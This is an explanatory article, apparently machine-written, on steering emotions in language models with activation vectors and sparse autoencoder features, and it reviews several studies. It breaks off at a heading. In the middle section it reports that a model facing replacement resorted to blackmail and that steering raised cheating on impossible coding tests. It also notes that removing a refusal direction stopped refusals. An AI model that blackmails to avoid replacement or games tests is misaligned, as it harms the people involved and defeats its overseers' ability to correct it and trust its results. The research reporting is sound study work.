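# Compositional steering: whether emotions and styles in language models arise only from combinations of internal features

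## What features, steering and composition mean

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To choose each token, it computes long lists of numbers, called its internal activity. Anyone who runs the model on their own machine can change these numbers while the model runs. Steering means changing the model's output in this way, usually by adding a vector (a list of numbers that has a direction and a length) to the activity. It doesn't change the trained weights, and it can make the model's prose sadder, angrier or more formal without any instruction in the prompt.

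Most work on steering emotions in language models adds one vector per emotion. Compositional steering adds several vectors at once, and some researchers who tried it reported emotions that appeared only when the vectors were combined. These reports raise the question of whether an emotion such as joy has its own direction inside the network or exists only as a combination of features. The answer depends a good deal on how "feature" and "combination" are defined.

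### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass each token through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how the layers are connected. Each token starts as a vector, called its embedding. Every layer takes a linear projection of the current vector as input, computes something from it, and adds the result back to the vector. The sum of the embedding and everything the layers have added so far is called the residual stream. It has 4,096 dimensions in Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B and 3,584 in Google's open model Gemma 2 9B.

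What a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it. A researcher who adds a vector halfway through the model is therefore doing what a layer does, and every later layer works from the altered sum. Elhage and colleagues also point out that the stream has no privileged axes, because rotating the whole space, along with the matrices that connect to it, would not change the model's behavior. So there is no special reason to expect the 17th number in the vector to mean anything. Researchers look for meaning in directions instead, and they call a direction a feature if it seems to represent something.

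### Steering with averaged examples

Write $h$ for the residual stream at one layer and one token position. Steering replaces it with

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v,$$

where $v$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$, the coefficient, sets how strongly it applies. The commonest way to find $v$ uses contrasting examples. One collects $N$ pairs of texts, $x_i^+$ with the wanted quality and $x_i^-$ without it, runs the model on all of them, and averages the differences:

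$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h(x_i^+) - h(x_i^-)\right).$$

The method is called contrastive activation addition. An earlier version used only a single pair, according to *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026). Averaging over many pairs helps because accidental differences in topic or wording tend to cancel, while consistent differences remain, including unintended ones. If every joyful example is also longer than its partner, the vector will partly represent length as well as joy.

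Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used a variant in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026). For each of 171 emotion words, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, and they averaged the residual stream over each story from the 50th token on. They subtracted the mean across all the emotions from each emotion's average, to contrast that emotion with emotions in general. They then removed the main directions of variation found in emotionally neutral text.

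The coefficient $\alpha$ alone is a poor measure of how strongly a model is steered. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) stresses that the typical size of the residual stream varies with depth and between models, so the same $\alpha$ can be a relatively small change in one layer or model and a large one in another. Expressing the strength as a fraction of the stream's usual size at that layer accounts for this. For example, Sofroniew and colleagues use a strength of 0.5 to mean a vector half as long as the average residual stream at that layer.

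### Sparse autoencoders

Averaged examples only find what the researcher thought to contrast. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) works without labels. It is a small network trained to rewrite the residual stream as a sum of a few active features drawn from a very large set:

$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad h \approx b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i d_i.$$

The encoder, on the left, gives each feature an activation $z_i$, which is zero for most features at any moment. The decoder, on the right, multiplies each activation by that feature's vector $d_i$ and adds the results. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) calls $d_i$ the feature's decoder direction and $m$ the size of the dictionary, the full set of features the SAE has learned. As *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes, training balances keeping the sum close to the original activity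 against keeping few features active at once.

The dictionary is normally made far larger than the number of dimensions because models are thought to pack more features into their activity than it has dimensions, with some overlap between the features. This conjecture is called superposition. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Presa and Oliveira, 2026), the study at the centre of the dispute over joint emotions, uses a Llama SAE with 131,072 features for 4,096 dimensions, or 32 per dimension.

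To steer with one SAE feature, a researcher adds its decoder direction. To steer with several, the researcher adds a weighted sum over the chosen set $S$:

$$v = \sum_{i \in S} \alpha_i \frac{d_i}{\lVert d_i \rVert}.$$

Because the formula divides the decoder direction by its length, $\lVert d_i \rVert$, $\alpha_i$ is the length of the vector added for feature $i$. Presa and Oliveira's recipe for joy in Llama uses this formula, with a coefficient of 8.0 on a feature that they connect with excitement and 4.5 on one that they call the "reverent-grateful self". For the first twelve emotions they catalogued, the coefficients on single features range from 8 to 14 in Llama and from 200 to 1,200 in Gemma. The likelier cause of this gap is a difference in the size of the two models' residual streams. Presa and Oliveira attribute it mainly to the different lengths of the two dictionaries' decoder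 directions, but that can hardly be right, since the formula divides those lengths out and the Llama lengths they list are only between 0.87 and 2.14.

The weighted sum is itself a single vector. The later layers receive only this total, which doesn't show which features were added. Whether it counts as one feature or several therefore depends on the SAE's dictionary, and a different SAE trained on the same model might have one entry where the first had two.

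### The linear representation hypothesis

These ideas are based on the linear representation hypothesis. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) describes it as the claim that a layer represents a set of features as a weighted sum of vectors, one for each feature. The hypothesis goes back to word embeddings, the vectors that earlier systems assigned to words, where subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gave a vector near "queen".

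Chris Olah, writing in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), thought that his team's earlier definition had combined two separate claims, that each feature is one-dimensional and that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense. He cared much more about the second. A feature such as the day of the week might form a ring and need more than one dimension, and most interpretability work could adapt to that. But much of it would have to start again if features did not add and scale. Olah reduced linearity to two tenets, and *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) reproduces them.

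In composition as addition, "the presence of a feature is represented by adding that feature." Olah's example is feedback in an informal style, which the model would represent as the vector for feedback plus the vector for informal writing.

The more intense a feature is, the longer its vector. If a text is probably about Monday but leaves some doubt, the vector in the Monday direction should be shorter than it would be for a text that is clearly about Monday.

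Olah offered these definitions as working notes and said he was not at all confident they would last. An SAE cannot settle whether both tenets hold, because they are built into its decoder, which returns a sum of scaled directions for any activations. It remains open how much that sum leaves out and whether the rest of the network uses those directions.

### Three claims under one word

People who call a model's emotions or styles "compositional" may be claiming any of three things.

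The mildest claim is that an internal state is a sum of features. This is the first of Olah's tenets and concerns only what is represented in the residual stream.

A stronger claim is that the effects of features on behaviour add. If one feature raises the joy of the text by two points on some scale and another raises it by three, together they raise it by five. Anyone who picks features one at a time and then combines them relies on something like this.

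The last claim, which is nearly the opposite, is that a behaviour is a joint-only effect, meaning that it appears when several features are steered together but not when any one of them is steered alone. Presa and Oliveira use "compositional emotions" in this sense.

Compositional steering also has an engineering meaning. In *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) use it to mean getting several known behaviours in one answer, such as a reply that is both in French and one sentence long. The goal is for each behaviour to appear intact. Joy made from excitement and reverence, by contrast, would be a third quality that neither part had.

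It is tempting to slide from the claim about representation to the claim about behaviour. The activity is a sum, so surely the effects must be sums too. They would be if everything between the steered layer and the measured behaviour were affine, meaning a constant plus a weighted sum of the inputs. Suppose the behaviour has a score $F(h) = c + w \cdot h$, and steering adds $a$, $b$ or both. Then

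$$F(h + a + b) - F(h) = w \cdot a + w \cdot b,$$

which is exactly the effect of $a$ alone plus the effect of $b$ alone. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, prove a general version of this for SAE features. They also note that the linearity of the decoder does not settle the matter, since later computation can make features reinforce or suppress one another.

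Later layers are not affine. Attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens, is a clear case. In Elhage and colleagues' notation, how much one token attends to another depends on a product $x^\top M y$, where $x$ and $y$ are the residual streams at the two positions and $M$ is a matrix that the model has learned. Add $a + b$ at both positions and multiply out. Among the terms are

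$$a^\top M b + b^\top M a,$$

and these are absent both from the run with $a$ alone and from the run with $b$ alone. The model then puts the scores through a softmax, a function that turns them into proportions summing to one, and this bends things further.

The multilayer perceptron, the other main part of a layer, can also produce a joint-only effect. For example, a unit might output zero until its input passes 1, and then output the excess. If features A and B each supply 0.6, either alone produces nothing, but together they produce 0.2. The residual stream contains an ordinary sum of the two features, and the joint-only effect appears one layer later. Joint-only effects are therefore no evidence against the claim that internal states are sums of features. Nor is a good SAE reconstruction evidence that the features' effects on behaviour add.

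### The two-by-two design

To find out which of these claims holds for a given pair of features, a researcher needs four conditions: neither feature, A alone, B alone, and both, with the same prompts and the same coefficients throughout. Statisticians call this a two-by-two factorial design. Let $g$ be the score of the behaviour in each condition, such as the average rating for joy from an LLM judge, a language model asked to classify or score the steered text. The interaction contrast is

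$$g(AB) - g(A) - g(B) + g(\text{none}).$$

Another way to write the contrast is $[g(AB) - g(A)] - [g(B) - g(\text{none})]$, which is how much B adds when A is present minus how much it adds when A is absent. If the effects are additive, the contrast is zero. A nonzero contrast is an interaction, the part of the joint effect that the separate effects do not account for. The table gives invented joy ratings on a scale from 0 to 10.

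| Pattern | Neither | A alone | B alone | Both | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Reinforcing | 1 | 3 | 4 | 9 | 3 |
| Joint-only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 8 |
| Interfering | 1 | 6 | 5 | 4 | −6 |

Every joint-only effect is an interaction, because when the other three cells are equal, the contrast equals the rise in the last cell. Some interactions are not joint-only, as the reinforcing row shows. A and B each raise joy on their own there, so joy does not arise only from the pair, even though the pair raises it by more than the sum of their separate effects.

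The "neither" cell is easy to leave out, but the arithmetic depends on it. Without that baseline, the additive row is 3, 4 and 6, and the features seem to interfere with each other because 6 is less than 3 + 4. The scale also matters. With a pass mark of 5, the additive row becomes fail, fail, fail, pass, which looks joint-only. Ma and colleagues use the same contrast and extend it to larger sets of features, but they remove features that are already active instead of adding new ones.

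### Where the three views part

The work of Sofroniew and colleagues represents the view that each emotion has its own direction. They compute one vector for each emotion word, and adding that vector changes the model's text and stated preferences in the way the word would suggest.

The joint-only view comes from Presa and Oliveira. In Llama, they found no single feature for joy or adoration that passed their main yes/no test, but two features together produced joy, and three produced adoration. In Gemma, a single feature was enough for joy.

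Hewitt doubts that directions have fixed meanings. One vector, trained for the purpose, steered a model toward four different tasks when added at four different strengths. Two other vectors each steered toward their own task, but their sum steered toward a third task unrelated to either. These results count against the assumptions that scaling a vector changes only the intensity of its effect and that adding vectors combines their effects.

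The disagreement between the one-direction view and the joint-only view is narrower than it sounds. Presa and Oliveira's recipe adds up to one vector, so Llama too has a direction that produces joy, and an SAE might well split the Claude vector for "happy" into several features. The two views disagree about whether the emotion is a unit with its own entry or something the later layers make out of other units. An answer has to specify whether "units" means units of the model or of the SAE's dictionary.

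Hewitt disputes an assumption the other two share, that a direction keeps the same meaning when its length changes or another vector is added to it. On the joint-only view, the result of a combination should make sense given its parts, as joy arguably does given excitement and reverence. The results of adding Hewitt's trained vectors did not make sense in this way. If ordinary SAE features behave like those vectors, a combination that produces joy shows how the network responds to one vector at one strength, but is very little evidence of what joy is made of.

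## The view that each emotion or style has a direction of its own

The case for this view starts from the fact that language models learn to predict human writing. A frightened character acts differently from a calm one, so a model that tracks fear will predict the next line better. Sofroniew and colleagues think that Claude has learned a general concept of each emotion in this way, and that it uses the same concept when it processes a user's message, writes a story or answers as an assistant.

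If the concept of fear is a direction in the residual stream, one vector should respond to a frightening situation even if nobody mentions fear, and respond more strongly as the danger grows. Adding that vector should make the model write and choose as a frightened person might. The view is appealing because a single vector would account for all of these effects. Sofroniew and colleagues tested each prediction on one set of vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

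### From stories to vectors

The 205,200 stories used to compute the vectors came from everyday premises, such as a neighbour who wants to put up a fence or a chef who gets a harsh review. The prompt required Claude to convey the emotion through actions, dialogue and bodily sensations, and never to use its name or a direct synonym. Without this ban, the vector for "sad" might have represented little more than the word "sad".

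Let $\bar h_e$ be the average activity over the 1,200 stories for emotion $e$, and $\bar h$ the mean of these averages over all 171 emotions. The vector for the emotion is

$$v_e = (I - UU^\top)(\bar h_e - \bar h).$$

The factor $I - UU^\top$ removes the directions given by the columns of $U$, which are the main directions of variation (principal components) in neutral conversations between a person and an AI. Sofroniew and colleagues removed enough components to account for half of the variance in these conversations, and they report that their main findings also hold without this step.

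Subtracting $\bar h$ makes the 171 vectors sum to zero, so the vector for "happy" is the negative of the sum of the other 170. It represents how happy stories differ from the average of this list, so a list with fewer unpleasant emotions would give a somewhat different vector.

### What the vectors respond to

Sofroniew and colleagues first checked that each vector activates on text about its own emotion, using a large set of documents unrelated to the stories. They then wrote prompts that imply an emotion without naming it. News of a dog's death raised the activation of "sad", and a break-in while a phone was dying raised "afraid". In another test, a user reports having taken the painkiller Tylenol, and only the number giving the dose changes between prompts. As the dose rose to dangerous levels, "afraid" went up and "calm" went down, so the vectors can't have been responding to vocabulary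 alone.

Situations such as betrayal activated several vectors at once, but this does not establish that complex emotions are combinations of simpler ones. A vector's activation is a projection, which measures how far the model's activity points in that vector's direction, and the vectors overlap. If "angry" and "hostile" point in similar directions, activity exactly along "angry" would also activate "hostile". The same pattern could therefore come from a blend of emotions or from a single emotion whose vector is similar to others. In either case, the pattern is evidence about what the model represents when it processes a situation, and does not show what is needed to produce an emotion in the model's own text.

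Sofroniew and colleagues also repeated the procedure on dialogues in which the two speakers felt different emotions. They found one set of vectors for the current speaker's emotion and another for the other speaker's. The two vectors for the same emotion are nearly at right angles. It made no difference whether the speaker was the human or the assistant. Each emotion therefore has at least two directions, depending on whose emotion it is.

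### Steering choices

To see whether the vectors influence anything, Sofroniew and colleagues listed 64 activities, ranging from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people. They had Claude choose between every pair, in both orders, and converted the choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Being trusted scored 2,465 and helping with the fraud scored 583. They also measured how strongly each emotion vector activated on each activity's description. Activation of the "blissful" vector correlated with the Elo scores at 0.71, and activation of the "hostile" vector at −0.74.

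These correlations might have had some other cause, so Sofroniew and colleagues tested the effect of steering. They added a vector, scaled to half the average length of the residual stream, only at the tokens describing half of the activities, and left the other half unsteered. Steering with "blissful" raised the steered activities by an average of 212 Elo points, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by an average of 303. On the chess scale, a 212-point lead over an otherwise equal opponent means winning about 77% of the time, and a 303-point deficit means winning about 15%.

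The study steered Claude with 35 vectors. The better a vector had predicted Claude's choices before steering, the more it changed them when added, with a correlation of 0.85 between the two. This is probably the study's most persuasive result, because a vector that merely happened to vary with preference would not be expected to change it, let alone in the right direction and by roughly the right amount. However, the experiment measured choices between two options, whereas the dispute over joy is about whether the model's text expresses joy.

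### Steering behaviour

The vectors also changed what Claude did in longer tasks. In one safety test, Claude plays an email assistant that learns it is about to be replaced and that the executive responsible is having an affair. The test used an early version of Sonnet 4.5 because the final version recognised the test too often for the results to be useful. Without steering, the early version resorted to blackmail 22% of the time. Adding the "desperate" vector at a strength of 0.05 raised the rate to 72%, while adding the "calm" vector at the same strength lowered it to zero. Subtracting the "calm" vector raised it to 66%.

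Another test used programming tasks that no honest solution could pass. Raising the steering strength of the "desperate" vector from −0.1 to +0.1 increased the rate of cheating from about 5% to about 70%, and "calm" had roughly the reverse effect. When Sofroniew and colleagues subtracted "calm", the transcripts were full of capital letters and outbursts. But adding "desperate" could increase cheating with no visible sign of emotion in the text. An LLM judge that scores the emotional tone of the text would miss this, so a negative result from such a judge is weak evidence that a vector has no emotional effect.

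The "angry" vector had a less regular effect, with blackmail peaking at a strength of about +0.025 and then declining. At +0.1, Claude wrote to the whole company to expose the affair, which gave up the leverage that blackmail depends on. Sofroniew and colleagues attribute this to extreme anger disrupting the model's planning. Subtracting "calm" at a strength of 0.1 often led Claude to expose the affair too.

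This counts against a simple reading of Olah's second tenet, that a longer vector means a more intense version of the same thing. The internal emotion may well have become more intense, but the behaviour changed in kind. This is a much milder case than Hewitt's trained vector, which steered toward unrelated tasks at different strengths, because exposing someone out of rage still makes sense as anger. Even so, a researcher who tried only the highest strength and counted only blackmail could have concluded that anger has little effect.

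### Valence and arousal

The 171 vectors are related to one another. Fear lies close to anxiety, and joy close to excitement, while joy and sadness point in roughly opposite directions. Sofroniew and colleagues used principal component analysis to look for the main axes of this arrangement. The method finds the direction along which the vectors differ most, then the direction of greatest remaining difference at right angles to it, and so on.

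The first component accounts for 26% of the variance and runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second accounts for 15% and separates serene or reflective states from angry or playful ones. Psychologists have long described human emotion using two similar dimensions, valence (how pleasant it is) and arousal (how intense it is). For the 45 emotions that also appear in a study of human ratings, the first component correlated with valence at 0.81 and the second with arousal at 0.66.

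If these two axes were the whole story, the view that each emotion has its own direction would be in trouble. Every vector would be a sum

$$v_e \approx a_e p_1 + b_e p_2,$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two axes, and an emotion would be nothing more than its two coordinates. Anger and fear, which are both unpleasant and intense, would be almost the same vector. But the two components together leave 59% of the variance unaccounted for, and the steering results suggest that the rest matters. "Happy" and "sad" both reduced blackmail, although they have opposite valence. Adding "desperate" increased blackmail, and so did subtracting "nervous", although both are unpleasant.

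A fair reading is that each emotion's vector is the sum of a part it shares with other pleasant or unpleasant emotions, a part it shares with other intense or quiet ones, and a remainder. This makes emotions compositional only in the weakest sense, and it is compatible with each emotion having its own direction, because vectors that share parts can still point in different directions.

Researchers have also steered with the shared axes directly. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) builds one vector from the difference between positive and negative passages, removes ten neutral components, and adds the result at the middle layer of several open models. The steering strengths range up to the highest at which the text stays coherent and its valence detectably shifts. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) derives emotion vectors from 211,225 labelled texts and fits valence and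 arousal axes to them. The emotions form a rough circle on these axes. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (Choi and Weber, 2026) summarizes that work as finding that steering Llama and Qwen models along the axes shifted the emotional tone of the text steadily in the expected direction. So "pleasant" seems to have a usable direction just as "blissful" does, and which of the two is the basic unit depends on what one wants to explain.

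The geometry by itself is weak evidence for anything the model computes, and Sofroniew and colleagues treat it only as a sanity check. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) reports that in Google's Gemma 2 27B, the main axis of the emotion vectors already has a correlation of 0.48 with human valence ratings in the token embeddings, before the first layer, so much of the valence axis comes from the words themselves. The correlation for arousal starts at 0.18 and reaches 0.67 two-thirds of the way through the model.

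### Six emotions and their circuits

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, tested directly whether one direction makes a model's text express an emotion. They mainly used Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from Meta, and studied six emotions: anger, sadness, happiness, fear, surprise and disgust. They wrote 160 neutral scenarios and gave each a good, a neutral and a bad outcome, for a total of 480 short descriptions. They then instructed the model to reply to each description in each emotion.

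For every successful reply, they took the model's activity at the last token of the input. For each description, they subtracted the mean over the six emotions to remove what the description itself contributed to all six versions. They then averaged the results across descriptions to get one direction per emotion at each layer, and scaled each direction to length one.

To test the directions, they dropped the instruction to be emotional, used 480 new descriptions, and added the vector at layers 11 to 20:

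$$h \leftarrow h + 8\,\mathrm{RMS}(h)\,v_e.$$

Here $\mathrm{RMS}(h)$ is the typical size of one number in the residual stream. With 3,072 dimensions, the formula adds a vector about 14% as long as the stream's own vector at each of the ten layers, so the total change is considerable. An LLM judge was given the target emotion and assessed whether the style of each reply matched it. Overall, 91.22% of replies matched, with 99.58% for happiness but only 67.71% for surprise.

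Wang and colleagues then looked for the parts of the network that write these directions. They ranked the units in each multilayer perceptron by how much they push the stream along $v_e$, and ranked attention heads (the separate attention units within a layer) by how much the projection onto $v_e$ fell when they switched the head off. Switching off two to four units per layer removed most of the effect, and switching off more made little further difference. Some of this result is true by construction, because they chose the units for their contribution to the projection onto $v_e$ and then measured the damage by that same projection.

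Their last experiment doesn't have this problem, because they scored the text. They combined the top-ranked units and heads across all layers into a circuit for each emotion, limited to about 560 components, and raised the activity of these components by the amount typical of that emotion. The replies matched the target emotion 99.65% of the time, and the rate for surprise rose to 100%. The circuits for different emotions overlap by about 6% in their perceptron units and about 45% in their attention heads.

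These results mostly support the one-direction view, since each emotion has a direction and, to a large extent, its own set of units that write it. Surprise is harder to explain. One direction per layer may not be enough to produce it, or the circuit intervention may have been stronger. Wang and colleagues did not match the two interventions for strength, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

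When Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, steering worked more than 92% of the time for happiness and surprise but less than 5% of the time for anger, sadness, fear and disgust. They suspect that safety training makes the model resist negative emotions. But the model expressed all six emotions between 84% and 96% of the time when they told it to, so any resistance would have to be to the added vector and not to expressing the emotion. This matters for the dispute about joint-only effects because a model may be able to express an emotion even when a given vector fails to produce it.

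### Replications on open models

Claude's weights are not public, so other researchers have tried to repeat the Anthropic study on models that anyone can download. Some checked only the geometry, and others also steered the models.

Hollowell followed the original procedure as closely as possible on the version of Gemma 2 27B without assistant training, using 205,200 new stories written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The two main components account for 26.7% and 13.4% of the variance, very near the original figures. Valence replicated, but Hollowell does not count arousal as replicated because it had the right correlation only in late layers and only with the full list of 171 emotions. The families of similar emotions were also rather unstable, as about a third of the assignments changed when the clustering started from a different random seed.

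van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, used two smaller models, Gemma 4 E4B and Apertus 8B, with nine stories per emotion. Valence again came through clearly at the best layer. The correlation with arousal depended on which model had written the stories. It reached 0.45 with Gemma's stories and never exceeded 0.21 with those by Apertus. They also found that the valence axis does not keep the same direction from layer to layer, so a vector taken from one layer may not work at another.

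Hong (2026), in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, repeated the preference experiment on Llama 3.1 8B. The vectors identified the right emotion in 9 of 12 situations that did not name it, and they predicted the model's choices about as well as in Claude. When used for steering, however, only 3 of the 35 vectors moved preferences in the expected direction, and the correlation between prediction and steering effect was −0.962, almost perfect but with the wrong sign. Hong explains that pleasant vectors lowered the model's preference for unsafe and unpleasant activities more than they raised its preference for helpful ones, which pulled the average down. An earlier, smaller run without the unsafe activities gave the expected sign.

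Hong sees the strong correlation as evidence of a robust causal structure, but the effects are tiny. Steering with "content" lowered the steered activities by 4.6 Elo points, which would shift an even choice by less than one percentage point. Hong also steered at a single layer, whereas Sofroniew and colleagues steered at several. The experiment is better described as failing to reproduce the effect than as reversing it.

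Jeong (2026), in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, steered nine models with between 124 million and 3 billion parameters. A separate emotion classifier found the expected change in 37 of 40 cases. At higher strengths, some models repeated a single word, and others produced nonsense or drifted into Chinese. Jeong also reports that none of the models tested had opposite vectors for opposite emotions, and suggests that small models may lack the capacity for it. A simpler explanation is that Jeong subtracted the average for neutral text instead of the average over all emotions. The two are related by

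$$\bar h_e - \bar h_{\text{neutral}} = (\bar h_e - \bar h) + (\bar h - \bar h_{\text{neutral}}).$$

The second bracket is the same for every emotion. It represents emotional text in general, and it makes all the vectors more similar to one another, including those for "happy" and "sad".

| Study | Model | Valence (r) | Arousal (r) | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sofroniew and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.66 | Changes choices and behaviour |
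| Hollowell | Gemma 2 27B | 0.72 | 0.67, late layers only | Not tested |
| van der Ben and colleagues | Gemma 4 E4B | 0.83 at best layer | 0.41 at best layer | Not tested |
| van der Ben and colleagues | Apertus 8B | 0.76 at best layer | 0.45 at best layer | Not tested |
| Hong | Llama 3.1 8B | Not tested | Not tested | Tiny effects, wrong sign |
| Jeong | Nine small models | No opposite vectors | Not tested | Changes tone, but some models break down |

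The valence axis therefore replicates best, and it also depends most on the words themselves. There is good evidence that a single vector changes what Claude and Llama 3.2 3B write, but the evidence for other models is patchy.

### Styles and character

Researchers use the same approach to find directions for writing styles and character traits, which they call style vectors and persona vectors. A persona vector for flattery could come from contrasting flattering answers with frank ones. Wang and colleagues mention style vectors as an existing method of controlling emotional text. Sofroniew and colleagues cite earlier work that found directions for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), "evilness" and refusing requests. Removing the single direction for refusal from a model's activity was enough to stop it from refusing.

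Removing a direction can show that a behaviour depends on it, but not that adding the direction alone would produce the behaviour. If a behaviour needs features A and B together, removing A will stop it, even though adding A alone would never start it. The refusal result shows that the model relied on that direction, but refusal could still be a joint effect.

Other directions can also change a trait that has its own direction. Sofroniew and colleagues made Claude more sycophantic by adding the "happy", "loving" or "calm" directions, and harsher by subtracting them. They also describe work by Lu and colleagues, which found that a model's default assistant character is a blend of character types learned from human writing. If so, that character is a region in a space of possible characters, much as "joyful" is a region in the space of emotions.

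Character and style are supposed to persist, unlike the emotions in this study. The emotion vectors track the emotion that matters for the next few words, which can change from one phrase to the next. Sofroniew and colleagues trained a classifier to detect a speaker's lasting emotional state, including hidden emotions. It did well on text like its training data, but on ordinary documents its strongest activations had little to do with emotion. Steering at every token keeps the emotion constant in a way that the researchers couldn't find in the model's own activity. Some styles may still be simple units, since Presa and Oliveira report a single SAE feature for "show, don't tell" writing.

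### One direction, possibly many features

*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) objects that the consistent, discrete representations in Claude fit poorly with the finding in neuroscience that the same human emotion has variable neural signatures. Some of that consistency comes from the method. Averaging across 1,200 joyful stories gives a single vector even if the stories have several things in common or contain several kinds of joy.

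The SAE equation makes the point more exact. If each state is approximately a sum of decoder directions $d_i$ with activations $z_i$, then so is the difference between two averages:

$$\bar h_e - \bar h \approx \sum_i (\bar z_{i,e} - \bar z_i)\, d_i,$$

where $\bar z_{i,e}$ is the average activation of feature $i$ in the stories for emotion $e$, and $\bar z_i$ is its average over all the emotions. Every feature that is more active in joyful stories than in the others goes into the vector, in proportion to the difference. There could be one such feature or several hundred, and adding the vector steers with all of them at once.

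Suppose that joy in some model arose only from excitement and reverence together. Joyful stories would activate both features, the average would contain both, and adding the average would produce joy. The result would be the same if joy had its own feature. So Wang and colleagues' 99.58% for happiness does not contradict Presa and Oliveira, who found no single feature for joy in their Llama model. Experiments with averaged vectors can show that one direction is enough to produce an emotion, but not that one feature is. To test whether one feature is enough, a researcher would have to break the averaged vector into SAE features and steer with them individually.

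## The view that some emotions arise only from several features together

Presa and Oliveira steered with SAE features one at a time before trying combinations. They looked for a single feature for each of 27 emotions and found one for 24 of them in Llama. The remaining three were disgust, for which one candidate nearly passed, and joy and adoration. They concluded that the model has no single feature for joy or adoration and makes them out of others.

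A model could represent every combination of ten colours and ten shapes with a hundred separate features (a local code) or by combining twenty features, one for each colour and shape (a compositional code). Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom suggest that training may favour the compositional code because it is more flexible, but that SAEs are biased toward local codes. So a model might well represent an emotion such as joy by combining other features, while an SAE would still tend to learn a single feature for it.

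### How the study looked for features

Presa and Oliveira used the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. They steered about halfway through each network, at layer 15 in Llama and layer 20 in Gemma, with SAEs that other researchers had released. The Llama SAE keeps 50 features active at each token, and the Gemma SAE about 81.

The list of emotions comes from the psychologists Alan Cowen and Dacher Keltner, who derived 27 categories from people's reports of their own feelings. Presa and Oliveira wrote five short scenes for each emotion by hand. If the model under study had written the scenes, the features they found would have depended on how that model portrays each emotion. They used the scenes to find some of their candidate features, choosing those that were much more active on scenes of one emotion than on scenes of the others.

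Another source was vocabulary projection, also called the logit lens. A language model's last step compares the residual stream with a vector $u_t$ for each token $t$ in its vocabulary, and a larger dot product makes that token more likely. One can skip the remaining layers and compare a feature's decoder direction with these vectors directly:

$$s_t = d_i \cdot u_t.$$

The 25 highest-scoring tokens show roughly which words the feature promotes. For Llama's boredom feature, they include "boring", "boredom" and "bored". The calculation needs no prompt and takes seconds for the whole dictionary.

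An LLM judge then rated how well each candidate's 25 tokens fit a definition of the emotion, on a scale from 1 to 10. For some emotions, the prompt also included an instruction to give lower scores to candidates that leaned toward a similar emotion, such as boredom when the target was sadness.

In the last stage, Presa and Oliveira steered the model with the best candidates while it wrote a scene, and five LLM judges classified the result. For twelve of the emotions, each judge picked one emotion from a list of twelve, and a scene counted as a hit if at least three judges picked the target. For the other fifteen, the judges answered yes or no to whether the scene "primarily expresses" the emotion. Each single feature in Llama got two scenes on this test, and so ten votes.

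The ratings and the steering results often did not match. One Llama feature promotes forms of the word "comedy" and got a perfect 10, but it tended to produce scenes of embarrassment. A "beauty" feature also got a 10 but produced awe instead of aesthetic appreciation. The feature that produced awe in all three of its scenes has vague top tokens such as "atmospheric" and "feeling", and its rating was only 7. The words a feature promotes directly are therefore a poor guide to what the later layers do with it.

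### The catalogue of 27 emotions

The table shows how many emotions had a working single feature in the original search, which used the yes/no test for the last fifteen.

| Result for single features | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed, first 12 emotions | 12 | 12 |
| Confirmed, other 15 emotions | 12 | 3 |
| Partial | 1 | 5 |
| None found | 2 | 7 |

Among the fifteen in Llama, the features for fear, entrancement and nostalgia got all ten votes, and the other nine that passed got eight or nine. Craving and envy passed only after Presa and Oliveira raised the coefficient from 12 to 16. The best feature for disgust got six votes.

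Gemma did much worse, with only interest, joy and anxiety passing. Presa and Oliveira think part of the gap comes from how the two models write. Llama tends to name the emotion, while Gemma suggests it through scenery and images, so a judge may not accept it as the scene's main emotion. Llama's scenes used emotion words 1.89 times as often as Gemma's. When Presa and Oliveira instead had each judge pick one of the fifteen emotions, and also allowed other strengths and kinds of features, Gemma's total rose to 11.

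They also tried combinations in Gemma for the seven emotions that had no working single feature. None succeeded, typically because the total vector was so long that the text became incoherent. So the failure to find a single feature is not much evidence that an emotion is a combination. The case for joint emotions depends on finding a combination that works, and for emotions that happened only in Llama.

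Presa and Oliveira divide the successful single features into three kinds. Some promote the name of the emotion, as the boredom feature does. Others promote words for a setting or an atmosphere, which later layers turn into the emotion. The third kind, which includes the features for horror and satisfaction, mostly promotes word endings. The satisfaction feature's top tokens are "-fully", "-edly" and "-ful", yet all seven scenes written with it counted as satisfied. Presa and Oliveira suppose that these endings are common in the vocabulary of satisfaction, as in "gratefully", and that later layers supply the rest.

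If that is right, even a "single-feature" emotion can be built from many parts in the layers after the steered one, so the catalogue doesn't show that the model treats satisfaction as a simple unit and joy as a compound.

### Joy and adoration in Llama

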